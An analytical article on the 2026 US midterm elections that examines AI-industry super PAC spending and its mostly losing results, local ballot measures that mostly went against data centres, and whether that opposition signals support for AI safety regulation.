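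The general election also changed who will write state AI laws. By 5 November, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and won majorities in at least 11 more chambers (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They will control at least 50 of the country's 99 chambers, for the first time since before the 2010 elections. More Democratic seats do not automatically mean stricter rules, because some Republicans, such as Doug Fiefia in Utah, also want state AI laws.

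### The Senate race in South Carolina

Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, Stan reports. The AI industry spent more on this race than on any other competitive general-election race. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI industry's spending in support of Graham at nearly $4.1 million, including spending on her primary runoff.

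The national swing could account for most of the result, although the nickname suggests anger about data centres. In 2024 Trump won the country by 1.5 percentage points and South Carolina by about 18. In 2026, Beeton reports, Democrats led the national House vote by 14.2 points, a swing of nearly 16. The same swing in South Carolina would have left Graham about 2 points ahead. Data centres, the candidates themselves or other local issues may have helped Andrews make up the rest.

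### Where the AI money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, $50.2 million of it to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). But they spent roughly $27 million on the fight over Alex Bores, where even attacks on him count as helping Democrats because his rivals were Democrats too. In all other races combined, AI groups spent more to help Republicans.

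By late October, the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The article also found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which would be about $3 million. These figures exclude any spending in the last five days before the election.

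Both networks had reasons to avoid close races. Spending openly on a candidate had become riskier as AI grew less popular, and a candidate who is sure to win can still be useful to them. Sledge told The Intercept that the goal may be to gain "a few friends in Congress" who can stop regulation. If so, the networks' spending in safe seats may affect AI policy even though it did not change who won.

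The AI groups did badly in the competitive races they entered. The table combines results from White and Stan and includes some smaller groups outside the two networks.

| Race | AI spending | Republican's result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Rogers (R) | Lost |
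| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Won |
| North Carolina's 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Lost |
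| Alabama's 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado's 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Lost |

The Republican candidate lost eight of these nine races, regardless of which AI group was involved or what it wanted, so the results mostly show that it was a bad year to back Republicans. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own candidate lost in Alabama.

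Cryptocurrency groups suffered a larger defeat in Ohio, where they spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, out of the Senate. Fairshake, the crypto network whose methods Leading the Future copied, had taken credit for Brown's defeat in 2024. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that legislators now have less reason to fear such groups. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill in 2027 can therefore weigh Brown's win as well as Bores's loss. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

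### What the data-centre measures did

Local ballot measures let voters decide an AI-related question directly, without persuading a legislator or waiting for a suitable candidate. Of the 41 measures on 3 November, voters approved 27 that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that favoured them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments, including data centres. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The table groups Bonatesta's results by legal effect.

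| Voters' decision | Measures | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | No new data centres |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Bans with narrow exceptions, or on large sites only |
| Approved moratoriums | 3 | Maine | Six-month pause |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Data centres only on suitably zoned land |
| Required voter approval | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Public vote on certain large developments |
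| Required financial guarantees | 1 | Ohio | Condition for certain tax breaks |
| Rejected new sites | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada | Land stays closed to data centres |
| Rejected negotiating terms | 1 | Ohio | Village cannot use the proposed terms |
| Opposed data centres in advisory votes | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio | None |
| Rejected an extra review | 1 | North Dakota | No new hurdle for developers |

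Nine of the 40 results against data centres were only advisory. The others differ greatly in strength. A six-month pause may just delay a project, while a ban written into a city's charter usually takes another public vote to undo. State legislatures can often override local rules, as Congress can override state AI laws.

Residents can force a vote in two main ways. They can collect signatures for an initiative, which proposes a new rule, or for a referendum, which challenges something the council has already passed. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned four parcels of land for a proposed $6 billion data centre. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35% of the number of people who had voted in the last election for governor, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. They handed in 1,529, and in November voters rejected all four rezonings.

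Many attempts fail before anyone votes. A campaign in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures it needed. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, also in Missouri, could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax breaks. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the disputed ordinance, which cancelled the vote and left the council free to pass a new ordinance.

Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so their 40 wins out of 41 overstate the opposition in a typical town. But opposition is clearly widespread. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan campaign, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the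 US, and They Lost*).

### Whether AI moved votes

Surveys differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. More than half said data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). The results probably differ because voters were rating an issue in the first survey and ranking it against others in the second.

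Even if everyone in Cygnal's 1% had switched from Republicans to Democrats, the margin would have moved by only 2 points. That could decide a very close race, but it is small compared with the national swing of nearly 16 points. Applying that swing to Trump's 2024 margins puts Democrats ahead in Ohio, Iowa and Texas without adding any effect from AI.

The exit polls show a link between data centres and voting. Most voters who opposed having one in their community backed Democrats, and CBS News (2026) found that such voters in Ohio chose Brown. But most Republicans also opposed local data centres, and still voted mainly for Republicans. The advocacy group Climate Power published a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*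 (2026). Voters who already preferred Democrats would probably trust them more on data centres too, so the advantage does not show that the issue won Democrats votes.

Data centres may have influenced politicians more than they influenced the results. In the discussion that Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, still lost. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a statewide pause on construction and can now pursue it, whatever the reason people voted for her.

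Georgia voters also had a more direct way to influence data centres, because they elect the five members of the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities. Ruddock reports that Democrats won two seats in 2025, when the effect of data centres on electricity bills was a major issue, and a third in 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996.

### Data centres and AI safety

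Opposition to data centres is weak evidence that voters want safety rules for AI models. Voters were worried about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also stresses pollution. A data centre that used clean power and little water would address many of these complaints, even if the AI models it ran were dangerous.

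The two concerns overlap. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the same discussion that wider anxieties about AI had shaped how people saw data centres. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, said people in focus groups had called them "soulless" and worried about surveillance. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So the anger may make legislators more willing to vote for AI regulation of any kind.

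It could also lead legislators to regulate only data centres. A member who votes to end tax breaks for data centres can tell angry constituents that they have acted on AI, without taking a position on audits or emergency shutdowns. None of the 41 measures covered the safety of AI models, so constituents who want safety rules still have to tell their legislators directly.
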